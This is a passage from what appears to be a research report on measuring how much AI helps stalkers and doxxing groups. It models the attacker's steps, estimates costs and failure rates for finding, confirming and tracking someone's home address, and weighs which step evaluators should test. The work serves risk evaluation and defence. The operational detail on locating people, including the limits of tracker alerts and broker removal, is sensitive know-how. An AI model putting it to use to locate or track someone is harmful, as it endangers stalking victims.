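Tracking someone for four weeks with five cars cost 770 times as much as using a GPS device. A radio beeper saved far less than GPS, which removed the labor, because agents still had to follow the beeper by car. Bankston and Soltani propose a legal rule of thumb that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance tenfold. They compare each technique with the previous generation. By the same logic, an AI tracking tool should be compared with GPS rather than with a five-car team.

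These figures don't apply directly to a stalker. The row for carrier location data is irrelevant to him because carriers sold that data to police. A stalker who watches the victim himself spends time instead of wages, but he can't stay awake for all 672 hours in four weeks, and the victim may recognize him. Few stalkers need continuous coverage, though. One who wants to know when a woman leaves work might learn it in a few evenings. A partner with access to the victim's phone can track her without paying anything.

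Consumer trackers have made the device very easy to buy. In 2021 Apple began selling the AirTag, a coin-sized Bluetooth tag for finding lost keys, for $29 with no monthly fee. It reports its position through other people's nearby Apple devices. This would have saved police little, since $200 of the $240 was agents' time. But a stalker doesn't bill for his own time, so the device and the monthly fee were most of his cost.

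Phone makers responded with alerts, and since May 2024 both iPhones and Android phones have been able to warn their owners when an unknown tracker of a compatible type is moving with them. The price of the tracker stayed the same, but the stalker now runs a higher risk that the victim finds it and takes it to the police, who may be able to trace it to an account. The alerts don't help if the stalker gets the location from the victim's own phone through a shared account. It is also unclear how often the alerts work in practice, so the failure rate for this method should be given as a wide range.

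A stalker also has to get near the victim's car or bag to plant a tracker, so they must already have found the victim. A language model doesn't change that. It could instead work out the victim's routine from their posts, but only if the victim posts a lot.

Keeping a home address current is a separate and much cheaper job, because most people don't move often. In *Predictors of locating women six to eight years after contact*, a quarter of 1,500 women aged 65 and over needed tracing after six to eight years. Younger people move more, but repeating a cheap lookup every few months would eventually catch most ordinary moves. Repeated lookups will work least well on a victim who has just moved and is trying to stay out of the records.

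### What makes searches more expensive

Some records are hard to get because the law restricts them. A 1994 federal law limits who can get drivers' details from US motor vehicle departments. Other records are open to anyone willing to make the effort. Sherman's example is criminal records in Washington, D.C., where a requester typically fills out a form with details including the subject's Social Security number and may have to show identification to an officer. This costs little money, but it requires a trip during business hours and leaves a record of who asked, which matters to someone planning a crime.

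Brokers remove much of this friction by copying public records into one searchable place, and most US privacy laws let them. Sherman found in 2023 that every state consumer privacy law exempted information lawfully available from government records. A later review by Sherman of 19 such laws found that none stopped brokers from selling home addresses taken from property records or court filings, according to a WIRED report reposted in beSpacific's *How Data Brokers Can Fuel Violence Against Public Servants*. New Jersey lets judges, prosecutors and police have their home addresses taken down, and the Daniel Anderl law does much the same for federal judges. But Adler and colleagues point out that neither law covers ordinary victims of stalking, and that the agency's new leadership withdrew a proposed federal rule to restrict brokers before it took effect.

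Everyone else can opt out site by site, or pay a company to do it. Consumer Reports tested both methods with 32 volunteers. It signed up 28 of them with seven removal services, four people to each, and opted the other four out by hand. After four months, the services had removed 117 of 332 profiles, or 35%, while opting out by hand had removed about 70%. Individual services removed between 4% and 68%, and price was a poor guide to performance. One service at $19.99 a year removed 65%, while two that cost around $100 removed 6% or less. The samples were tiny, and the testers gave the services little information and didn't answer follow-up questions, so a diligent customer might do better. A study by He and colleagues got a similar overall result, with services removing 48.2% of the records they found.

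These removal rates look less protective once you consider that an attacker needs only one current profile. Each volunteer began with about 12 profiles, so a 35% cut leaves nearly 8, and even a 70% cut leaves 3 or 4. Every volunteer who used a service still had information on some of the sites at the end. Removal probably deters people who check one site and give up, but it would barely slow a patient searcher. Finding someone would take much more effort if removal got close to 100%.

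California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026, lets a resident send one free request to every broker on the state's register. Since August 1, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, brokers have had to collect new requests at least once every 45 days and delete the data. CalPrivacy, the state agency that runs the platform, counted 325,000 sign-ups by July in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Its *DROP FAQ* (2026) reported over 550,000 sign-ups by early October, about 1.4% of Californians, and over 650 brokers. Of those who signed up, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more.

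The agency doesn't say how many of those deletions were at people-search sites, and brokers may keep information that comes from public records, the source of many home addresses. A request can take up to 90 days, a long time for someone in hiding. The platform reaches only brokers on the register, and He et al. (2024) found that 71.7% of the brokers covered by removal services weren't on any of the four state registers.

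The results also depend on what brokers report about themselves. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) compared the figures on privacy requests that brokers posted on their websites with those they gave California's register, which should have been identical. The figures matched exactly for only 5.9% of brokers. One broker reported over 29 million requests on its site but 2,537 in the register. California has started to enforce its registration rules. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns of a $200 fine for each day that false information stays in the register, and Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine for a Virginia broker that registered late.

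An evaluator working on California should therefore date the baseline carefully, since an address that cost $3 in July 2026 may be harder to find a year later. AI could also make addresses harder to find. In September 2026 the newsletter Indicator listed a free add-on for AI agents that its makers say removes a person's listings from broker sites. If such tools work well, AI may make it cheaper to hide an address as well as to find one.

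### Recording the estimates

Each estimate should be a range, recorded with its source, the date of the data, the country, and what the searcher knew at the start. The searcher's starting knowledge is easy to forget and can matter most, because the same vendor will look excellent to a researcher with a birth date and poor to someone with a common name and a guess. Failure rates should be conditional, meaning the share of attempts that fail at a step once the earlier steps have succeeded. Otherwise one wrong match gets counted twice, as a failure to find the address and again as a failure to confirm it.

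Noting why a range is wide helps show whether more research would narrow it. An address costs between $0 and $28 because different products have different prices, and more research won't change that. The range for linking is wide because hardly anyone has measured it, and a few dozen timed searches would narrow it a great deal.

The evaluator should also record whether an attacker can pay to get past a step instead of using skill. If so, a free model saves them at most the price, so uplift is small when the price is low. Collecting public posts, finding a listed address and publishing it were all cheap before AI agents existed, so a model can add little to any of these steps for a single target. Hiring an investigator to do the linking, however, is expensive and creates a witness, so a model might give some attackers an ability they couldn't safely have bought.

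There is almost no price data for the last step, acting. Posting someone's details takes minutes, though a platform may remove them. Going to their home requires travel and risks arrest, and money does little to replace the willingness to do it. The table's entries for acting and its cost range for linking are therefore judgments. The rest come from the studies above and apply to adults in the United States.

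| Step | Cost without AI | Can money replace skill? | Failure rate at this step | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect traces | Free for public posts; about 2.5 hours to read 37,000 words | Mostly | Unknown; depends on how much the target has posted | Medium for cost, low for failure |
| Link them to a name | $100 to $3,000 of skilled time | Partly, by hiring an investigator | Unknown from account to name; 52% from name to account in one study of people who weren't hiding | Low |
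| Find an address | $0 to $28 and a few minutes | Yes | 12% to 28%; higher for people who have just moved | High for cost, medium for failure |
| Confirm it is the right person | Seconds with a known birthday; otherwise hours or days, perhaps a trip | Partly | 23% of traced people lacked a confident match, even with birth dates and old addresses | Medium for failure, low for cost |
| Keep a home address current | Repeat lookups at the same price | Yes | Low for ordinary moves; high for a victim in hiding | Medium |
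| Follow daily movements | Nothing with access to the victim's phone; about $30 for a consumer tracker; $240 for four weeks of police GPS; $33,600 or more for agents | Yes, if the attacker can get near the victim | Unknown since tracker alerts arrived | Medium for cost, low for failure |
| Act | Minutes to post; travel and the risk of arrest to turn up | Hardly | Unknown | Low |

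## Working out which step limits the attacker

Which step limits an attacker depends on what the attacker is short of. An attacker with a deadline is short of time, one with a single target mostly needs every step to work, and a group with a long list of targets needs enough people at its slowest step. Prices and failure rates alone don't identify the limiting step, because the most expensive step may not be the one that fails most often, and neither has to be the step where a backlog forms. Each of the three situations has a simple mathematical model, and an evaluator can run all three models in an afternoon.

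The table gives an invented example to try them on. Each success rate is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. The AI helps only with linking, which includes collecting the posts.

| Step | Hours without AI | Success without AI | Hours with AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link the account to a name | 6 | 30% | 0.1 | 67% |
| Find an address | 0.5 | 70% | 0.5 | 70% |
| Confirm it is the right person | 3 | 60% | 3 | 60% |
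| Physically approach them | 8 | 50% | 8 | 50% |
| Whole chain | 17.5 | 6.3% | 11.6 | 14.1% |

### Total time

When one person does the steps in order, the length of an attempt is the sum of their times. If a step takes a share *f* of the total and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole attempt becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

However fast the step becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*). This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described the limits of adding processors to a computer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents, where the agents replace the processors and the thinking that only a human can do sets the limit. That limit can be very low. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, calculates that if a step takes a fifth of the time, making it 20 times faster makes the whole job only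 1.235 times faster. Making the step instant would raise that to 1.25.

In the example, linking takes 6 of the 17.5 hours, or 34%. AI makes linking 60 times faster, which cuts the whole attempt to 11.6 hours and makes it 1.5 times faster. Further progress in linking could save at most another six minutes.

The maximum speed-up is much higher when AI takes over most of the steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in a computer intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions. If effort is roughly proportional to time, the remaining 10–20% would limit the speed-up to five to ten times.

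It also matters whether the automated steps are next to each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automation depend partly on how tasks are arranged, since AI can take over a series of neighboring tasks at once. If an AI handled the linking, address lookup and confirmation in one run, the attacker would have only one result to read. If the attacker had to look up the address by hand, they would also spend time passing work to and from the AI, which the formula leaves out.

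The formula also counts working hours, which can differ a lot from elapsed time. A stalker who can only travel on Saturdays will arrive on the same Saturday whether linking took six hours or six minutes.

### Chained success

An attacker with one target and plenty of time cares more about whether the attempt works at all. If every step has to succeed, the chance of success is the product of the individual rates:

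*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

In the example, the chance of completing the whole chain is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 6.3%. AI raises the success rate of linking from 30% to 67%, a factor of 2.2, which raises the chance for the whole chain by the same factor, to 14.1%. This holds for any step, so doubling the success rate of an easy step would help as much as doubling that of a hard one. But an easy step's success rate usually can't double, because a step with success rate *p* can improve by a factor of at most 1/*p*, which is 3.3 for linking and only 1.4 for finding an address.

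The least reliable step therefore has the most room to improve. AI changes which step that is, from linking to the physical approach, which still fails half the time.

For a former partner who already knows the victim's name, the chain starts at the address step. That chain takes 11.5 hours and succeeds 21% of the time with or without the AI, so the AI doesn't help this attacker.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year and the damage per successful attack. To save their experts' time, the researchers didn't ask for new estimates for any step with a baseline probability of at least 85%. This sacrifices little accuracy, because even a perfect AI could improve such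 a step by a factor of at most 1.18.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, to divide the credit when AI improves several factors at once. When the factors multiply, each factor's credit is the logarithm of its gain. Suppose AI also raised confirmation in the example from 60% to 66%, a gain of 1.1. The logarithm of that is 0.10, and the logarithm of linking's gain of 2.23 is 0.80, so linking would get 89% of the credit and confirmation 11%.

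The claim that a gain passes through in full assumes that AI doesn't change the success rates of later steps, but it may. Suppose half the accounts belong to people who post a lot and half to people who post little. Without AI, the attacker can link 50% of the first group and 10% of the second. AI raises these rates to 90% and 44%, so the average still goes from 30% to 67%. But the attacker may also find addresses less often for people who post little, say 40% of the time against 76% for the others. The newly linked targets are then harder on average, so the success rate for addresses drops from 70% to 64%, and the whole chain works 12.9% of the time instead of 14.1%.

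But automating one step can also improve the others. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, as the success rates do here. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, so automating one task changes the value of automating the others. The stalker in the example saves 5.9 hours on linking. If spending those hours on confirmation raised its success rate from 60% to 75%, the chain would succeed 17.6% of the time, but a test that covered only linking would not measure this effect.

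### Hours per success

For an attacker who can move on to a new target whenever a step fails, time and reliability combine into an average number of hours per success:

*H* = *t*₁/(*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ) + *t*₂/(*p*₂…*p*ₙ) + … + *t*ₙ/*p*ₙ

Here *t* is the time each step takes. For every success, the attacker in the example makes two physical approaches (16 hours), 3.3 confirmations (10 hours), 4.8 address searches (2.4 hours) and 15.9 attempts at linking (95 hours). Linking accounts for 77% of the total of about 124 hours, but only 34% of the time in a single complete attempt. Early steps take more time overall than they seem to, because every later failure wastes the work that went into them.

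With AI the total falls to 29 hours, a 4.2-fold improvement. This assumes the attacker notices each failure immediately. An attacker who discovers a wrong name only after going through the whole chain needs 278 hours per success without AI and 82 with it, a 3.4-fold improvement.

Linking then takes less than one of the 29 hours. Raising its success rate from 67% to 100% would save this attacker only about 14 minutes per success, because they can try somebody else when a link fails. For someone fixated on one person, the same improvement would make success one and a half times as likely. An evaluator who reports that a new AI model is better at linking should therefore say which of these attackers they have in mind.

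### Throughput

A group that divides up the work behaves more like a factory. Suppose a doxxing group has one volunteer for each step, and each volunteer gives 30 hours a week. The group doesn't visit anyone, so it has no physical approach to make. If *c* is the number of targets a step can handle in a week, the group's output is the capacity of its slowest step:

*T* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Without AI, the group can link 5 accounts, look up 60 addresses and confirm 10 people a week, so it completes 5 targets. With AI it can link 300 accounts but still confirm only 10 people, so its output doubles and confirmation becomes the limiting step. A much weaker AI that took three hours per account would also have doubled the output.

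This rule comes from the study of production lines. In *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, Gershwin (2016) applies it to lines with unlimited room for unfinished work between machines, and defines the slowest machine as the one with the lowest average rate. A doxxing group can easily meet the condition of unlimited room, because a list of names takes up almost no space.

*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) proves several consequences of the rule for cybersecurity teams that use AI. When two steps tie for slowest, speeding up only one of them doesn't speed up the whole process. If confirmation also took six hours in the example, the group would still get through 5 targets a week however fast linking became. And if people have to do some steps at their old speed, the whole process can't go faster than the slowest of those steps, however much AI speeds up the others.

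Phetmanee also considers what happens when AI produces more leads than people can check. If the share of good leads stays the same, useful output stops rising once the checkers reach capacity. It falls only if the leads get worse as their number grows. The doxxing group's one checker can handle 10 names a week, so if the share of correct names drops from 60% to 40%, the group gets 4 correct names instead of 6. But with 300 names to choose from, the checker could start with the ones the AI is most confident about, and then a longer list would help. Phetmanee's results are proofs about an idealized pipeline, and he hasn't tested them on real teams.

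Output in this model means targets processed, including the ones the group gets wrong. If the group discovers its mistakes only at confirmation, correct results rise from about 0.6 to 2.8 a week, a 4.5-fold increase, because linking has also become more accurate.

The doubling depends on how the group works. If volunteers can switch jobs, output depends on the total time per target, which falls from 9.5 hours to 3.6, so the group gets through 2.6 times as many targets. If the group skips confirmation, its output rises twelvefold, from 5 targets a week to 60, and finding addresses becomes the limiting step.

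### Google DeepMind's survey of past attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in real cyberattacks by estimating how much effort each phase took. They chose thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. Each expert read detailed accounts of two attacks, covering what the attackers did and achieved in every phase. The experts then estimated how much effort a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI.

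The experts gave their answers as ranges, in days of work and direct spending, and rated their confidence in each. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the results wouldn't reproduce the original attackers' mistakes. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks. One expert assessed each of the other six, and a second expert then commented. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

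| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | Gets the software to run | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
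| Delivery | Gets the software to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machine from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The SolarWinds attack alone distorts the averages. Without it, the cost of actions on objectives drops from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share drops from 17.6% to 11%.

Reconnaissance is the attack phase most like searching for a person. It accounts for 19.2% of the total cost, so by Amdahl's formula, making it free would cut the cost of an attack by a factor of about 1.24. Making weaponization free would cut it by a factor of 1.56.

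The survey is a sensible way to find phases where AI could save attackers a lot of work, which is much of what Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to know, but it is less useful for finding the limiting step. The table lists 34 bottlenecks, or between two and three per attack, and the 10% rule doesn't single one out. The survey also has no failure rates. The experts were estimating the effort behind attacks that had already happened, so a phase that stops most attackers would look easy if the few who got past it did so quickly. A Google security expert also has skills that many attackers lack and can't buy.

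### Cheap steps with no substitute

The survey splits an attack into phases and asks for cost ranges, two features taken from *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020). The paper's method also helps with the problem of cheap steps. For each phase, the paper lists the resources the attacker must have, such as a skill, a device or a piece of information. Under each resource, it lists the ways of getting it, each with a cost range and a confidence score. The attacker needs every resource, but only one way of getting each.

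Haga and colleagues give the example of an attack on the electronic chart display that a ship's crew navigates by. The attacker needs a display to study and can buy the hardware for $10,000 to $30,000 or run a much cheaper software version. The target display has no network connection, so somebody has to get onto the bridge or bribe an insider. This makes the attack hard to deliver, and Haga and colleagues treat the missing connection as the main security measure.

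AI gives the attacker one more way to get a resource, and how much it helps depends on the ways they already have. If an ordinary lookup and an AI search each find 70% of addresses, together they find 91% when their failures are independent, but still only 70% when they draw on the same records and miss the same people.

If an attacker has no usable option for getting a required resource, the attack stops, however cheap that resource usually is. Haga and colleagues also rule out types of attacker who lack the skill, patience, access or willingness to break the law that a resource requires, even if they could afford it. Their method works best for specific attacks with few alternatives, and they advise against using it for attacks that could take many routes. An attacker can find an address through public records, relatives, old colleagues or a careless photograph, so an evaluator should model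 one attacker with a short list of realistic options.

The former partner case shows how a quick step can become the limiting one. Finding an address takes half an hour of that 11.5-hour chain, or about 4%, so it wouldn't count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule. Suppose the victim has moved and kept her new address out of the records, and the success rate for that step falls from 70% to 5%. The step still takes 4% of the time, but the chance of completing the chain drops from 21% to 1.5%, so finding her address is now clearly the limiting step. An AI that searched the same records faster would still provide no uplift, while one that could work out her new address from her relatives' posts might provide a great deal.

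A step can take a lot of time without limiting the attacker. The physical approach takes 8 of the 17.5 hours in the original example, more than any other step. But if the stalker is unemployed and has all week, halving that time won't lead to more completed attacks.

Economists have had the same argument about how to help poor countries grow. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments to find the constraint whose removal would directly do the most good, instead of starting with the biggest distortion. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would hardly raise growth if businesses had nothing they wanted to invest in.

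Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, define a factory's bottleneck in much the same way, as the machine whose speed, when changed alone, most affects the whole line. They concede that these effects are impossible to measure while the line is running and hard to calculate in advance, so they developed a method that uses indirect data. Evaluators face a similar difficulty, and cost shares are popular partly because they are much easier to get.

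Steps that take the attacker little effort but have no substitute also give defenders an opening. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links in the economy delay the gains from AI until most of them have been automated, while damage to a single link can be very costly. In an attacker's chain of steps, this means a defender can stop the attack by making one essential resource unavailable, without interfering with the steps that AI does well.

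### Running a sensitivity check

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes finding an attack's bottleneck steps as one use of models that estimate risk step by step. Many of the inputs are guesses, so an evaluator needs to know how easily different guesses could change which steps the model identifies as bottlenecks.

The simplest check is to improve one step at a time and recalculate the overall chance of success. Adding ten percentage points to a step's success rate, or making the step perfect, can show which step matters most. Raising the rate by 10% of its value can't, because that raises the overall chance by 10% whichever step is improved.

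| Step improved | Chain success with 10 points added, no AI | Chain success if the step never failed, no AI | Chain success if the step never failed, with AI linking | Speed-up if the step took no time, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 8.4% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 1.52 |
| Address | 7.2% | 9.0% | 20.1% | 1.03 |
| Confirmation | 7.4% | 10.5% | 23.5% | 1.21 |
| Physical approach | 7.6% | 12.6% | 28.1% | 1.84 |

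Without AI, the limiting step is linking for a stalker who needs the attempt to work, and the physical approach for one who is short of time. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of stalker they are dealing with should report both steps.

Next, the evaluator can replace each figure with a plausible range. In the example, varying the time for linking by hand from 2 to 60 hours gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 6.2 times. Varying the time for the physical approach from 2 to 40 hours gives a speed-up of only 1.1 to 2.1 times, so it is better to measure the linking time first.

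Changing one figure at a time can miss combinations that matter. Murray and colleagues addressed this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from its range and calculates the result. In the example, suppose the success rate without AI is between 10% and 60% for linking and between 20% and 80% for the physical approach, with every value equally likely. Linking is then the least reliable step in 73% of draws and the physical approach in the other 27%. Once AI raises the success rate for linking to 67%, the physical approach is the least reliable step in two-thirds of draws and confirmation in the rest.

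These percentages assume that the inputs vary independently, but a cautious target is probably harder both to link and to find. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may also be pessimistic about the others, which is why Murray and colleagues took all the values in a draw from the same expert. They also measured how much the spread of results changed when they fixed one factor, which shows where better data would help most. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in their cyberattack models. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, so an evaluator who includes new attackers should give their number an especially wide range.

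It also helps to work out how wrong a figure would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, linking stops being the least reliable step once its success rate without AI goes above 50%, the rate for the physical approach. An evaluator therefore only has to show that linking works less often than the physical approach, not whether it works 20% or 35% of the time. The rate for the physical approach will probably remain a guess, though.

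## Deciding whether to test the automated step or the limiting step

A sensitivity check often leaves an evaluator with two steps to consider. In the earlier example, AI mainly improves linking, and the physical approach then becomes the step most likely to fail. If the budget covers only one careful test, there are reasonable arguments for testing either step.

### The argument for testing the limiting step

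A test that can't change the estimate of uplift isn't worth running to measure uplift, however precise its results are. A developer might reasonably run one just to learn whether its new model is more capable than the old one, but it should present the result as a capability score, not as uplift.

The argument also depends on the claim that only improving the limiting step increases the number of completed attacks. This is almost exactly true of a group that divides up its work. With AI, the doxxing group in the example already links far more accounts than it can confirm, so linking them faster would not lead to more completed attacks. For a stalker with one target, the claim is too strong, because an improvement at any step raises the chance of success.

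Scores on steps other than the limiting one also mislead people. A headline that AI has made linking 60 times faster would exaggerate the threat from the doxxing group, whose output only doubles. Missing a real increase is probably worse. Suppose next year's model is no better at linking but cuts confirmation from three hours to one. The linking score would stay reassuringly flat while the group's output tripled from 10 targets a week to 30.

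An evaluator can often test part of the limiting step even when they can't test all of it. For example, nobody can ethically send volunteers to strangers' homes to see whether AI makes them more likely to go, but an evaluator can test whether a model can work out from invented posts when someone will be at home. If AI almost certainly can't help with the step at all, the evaluator can say so without running a test.

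### The argument for testing the automated step

The automated step is easy to test repeatedly. Once an evaluator has built a set of invented accounts, a model can work through them in a few hours, and the developer can run the same test on every new release. A trial with human searchers takes much longer, and the model may be out of date before it ends. But repeating the automated test is only useful while better models can still save an attacker much time on linking accounts, and a lone attacker soon has almost none left to save.

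Developers also control what their models do at the linking step. They can train a model to refuse to identify anonymous people, or watch for customers who use it to identify people in bulk, but they can't make a victim's relatives more discreet. This control is a good reason to put safeguards on linking if linking matters, but it isn't evidence that linking matters. Developers have just as much control over a model's help with confirming a match or inferring a new address.

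A better argument for testing the automated step is that the limiting step differs between attackers, and evaluators are often unsure what it is. A linking score helps estimate how much AI would help a fixated stranger, a doxxing group or a surveillance unit. A test of whether AI can find a woman who has just fled her husband applies to far fewer attackers. However, the linking score doesn't help estimate the risk from the husband, because he already knows her name.

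Removing one limiting step exposes the next, so a test built around today's limiting step may soon be obsolete. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 little-used Chrome extensions and asked it to find security flaws. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers had to check every report by hand, often because this required real-world actions such as creating social media accounts, and they confirmed flaws in only 19 of the 54. Finding possible flaws had become easy, so checking them was now the limiting step. Carlini and colleagues expected later models to do the checking too.

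The limiting step can change when a model improves, which is a reason to reconsider it after each improvement. This is a weaker reason to keep testing the automated step, because a linking score can show that linking no longer limits the attacker, but not which step now does.

### Testing the whole chain

Testing the whole chain would avoid having to choose between the two steps. Searchers, some with AI and some without, would start with an account and try to find and confirm its owner's address. This would also show how one step affects another, which single-step tests miss.

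The drawback of testing the whole chain is that it takes a larger trial. In the example, 12.6% of attempts reach a confirmed address without AI and 28.1% with it. An evaluator would need about 100 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference in linking alone, where AI raises the success rate from 30% to 67%, would take about 25 in each group. If searchers stop as soon as a step fails, the whole-chain trial needs nearly 900 hours of searching, compared with about 150 for the linking trial.

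A whole-chain test also leaves out the physical approach, and it covers only one kind of attacker. If the searchers have 20 hours each and good English, their results may not apply to an obsessive with six months. A whole-chain test makes most sense when the steps strongly affect each other, or when the evaluator has little idea which one is limiting. Recording where each attempt fails takes almost no extra work and would help identify the limiting step for the next test.

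### What limited spammers and fraudsters

Long before LLMs existed, security researchers were asking why criminals did so little of the damage they could do. Their answers mostly support looking at the limiting step, though some of the evidence is theoretical.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares an attacker whose costs barely rise with the number of victims, such as a spammer, with one who spends effort on each victim. In one documented campaign, spammers sent 350 million emails and took in $2,800. If they only broke even, a targeted attacker with the same budget could reach 386 people, spending an hour on each at the US minimum wage. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a targeted phishing email and 16% for a generic one. But for the spam campaign, that 4.5-fold gain would justify personalizing the emails only if doing so cost no more than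 a few thousandths of a cent per email.

The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to tell who they are. Most people are bad targets, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. A small number of very rich people pull up the average.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, applies the same reasoning to tricks that work well in isolation. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An evaluator who tested the trick on one willing volunteer would see it succeed and might conclude that many thefts would follow.

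An attacker also loses effort by choosing the wrong targets. Herley (2016) calculates in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if a share *d* of the population is worth attacking, and the attacker needs a share *T* of attacks to succeed, the evidence used to choose targets must be about *T*/*d* times as common among good targets as among bad ones. With one good target in 10,000 and a need for one success in 20, that ratio is 500. Mammograms, by comparison, flag 94% of women who have breast cancer and 6.5% of those who don't, a ratio of only 14.5. An attacker can be more selective, but will then also miss most of the good targets.

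Even a successful break-in may not produce any money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so password thieves need money mules, people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a way the bank can't undo. A mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits the business of stealing passwords, and cites anecdotal reports that stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. In that market, a careful test of password-stealing software would have measured the automated step accurately but provided almost no information about bank losses.

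These are mainly arguments about what a rational criminal would do. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues instead gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, traced the companies that supported the advertised sites, and placed over 100 orders for pills, fake watches and software to see who handled the money. They defined a bottleneck as a stage with few alternatives, ideally one where switching is also expensive.

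By that definition, concentration alone wasn't enough. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could buy new ones elsewhere, often for less than a dollar each. The banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, and the researchers couldn't find anyone willing to open a new merchant account in under five days. When the researchers kept ordering for another four months, they saw only one new bank.

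Three major pharmacy programs had moved to that new bank, which is also a reason for caution. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) also gave reasons to doubt that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam didn't sell goods directly.

A more basic problem with using *Click Trajectories* to choose an uplift test is that the study looked for the step where disruption would hurt spammers most, whereas an uplift evaluator wants the step where assistance would help attackers most. These can be the same step, but they need not be. Spammers already had banks that processed their orders, so a tool that found new banks faster might not have increased their sales.

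Another approach is to ask which steps a criminal can buy. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) studied eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. They labeled 1,500 listings by hand, trained a program to sort about 44,000, and used customer feedback to estimate the minimum number of sales. Tools and services for criminal businesses brought in over $8 million, about 93% of it from a category called cash-out, which was mostly stolen card details. The researchers found no listings for three of the components that criminal businesses need, including customer support to help extortion victims pay, and concluded that some steps were still hard to outsource.

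Sales figures are hard to interpret as evidence about limiting steps. Heavy spending on cash-out could mean that criminals can easily solve the problem with money, or that they are desperate for help with it. Some of the bestselling card numbers weren't real. A service missing from these markets may be sold elsewhere, by subscription or between people who know each other.

### How far this applies to stalkers

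Most of these studies assume that attackers want money and will stop if they expect to lose money. A stalker doesn't need a profit or a way to turn access into cash, and he doesn't have to work out who is worth attacking because he is only interested in one person. Herley acknowledges that many non-financial attackers achieve their goal as soon as they gain access, and leaves open which targets are most at risk from them.

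A stalker willing to spend any amount of time, effort or money would get uplift from AI only if it found someone he could never have found by hand. A test for this attacker should therefore measure whether people succeed when they have plenty of time, and largely ignore how much time they save. Real stalkers do have limits, but there are no good data on how much they would spend, in time, effort or money, before giving up.

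The arithmetic of false positives carries over better than the economics does. Suppose 10,000 people are equally likely to own an anonymous account, and a stalker wants to be 90% sure before he acts. He needs evidence that is about 90,000 times more likely to fit the owner than to fit any other candidate. Confirmation therefore limits him far more than it limits a doxxing group that doesn't mind accusing the wrong person.

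Looking for steps with few alternatives also still applies, because it doesn't depend on profit. There are many ways to find an ordinary home address, but very few to find a woman who has moved and cut off contact with everyone her husband knows.

Whether a step can be bought also matters, but less, because a stalker can't buy the nerve to act. There is one hint that ready-made services matter outside organized crime. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg and colleagues note that the most standardized services, such as paid attacks that knock a website offline, seem to attract mainly ordinary consumers who target other consumers.

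### When personal attention becomes cheap

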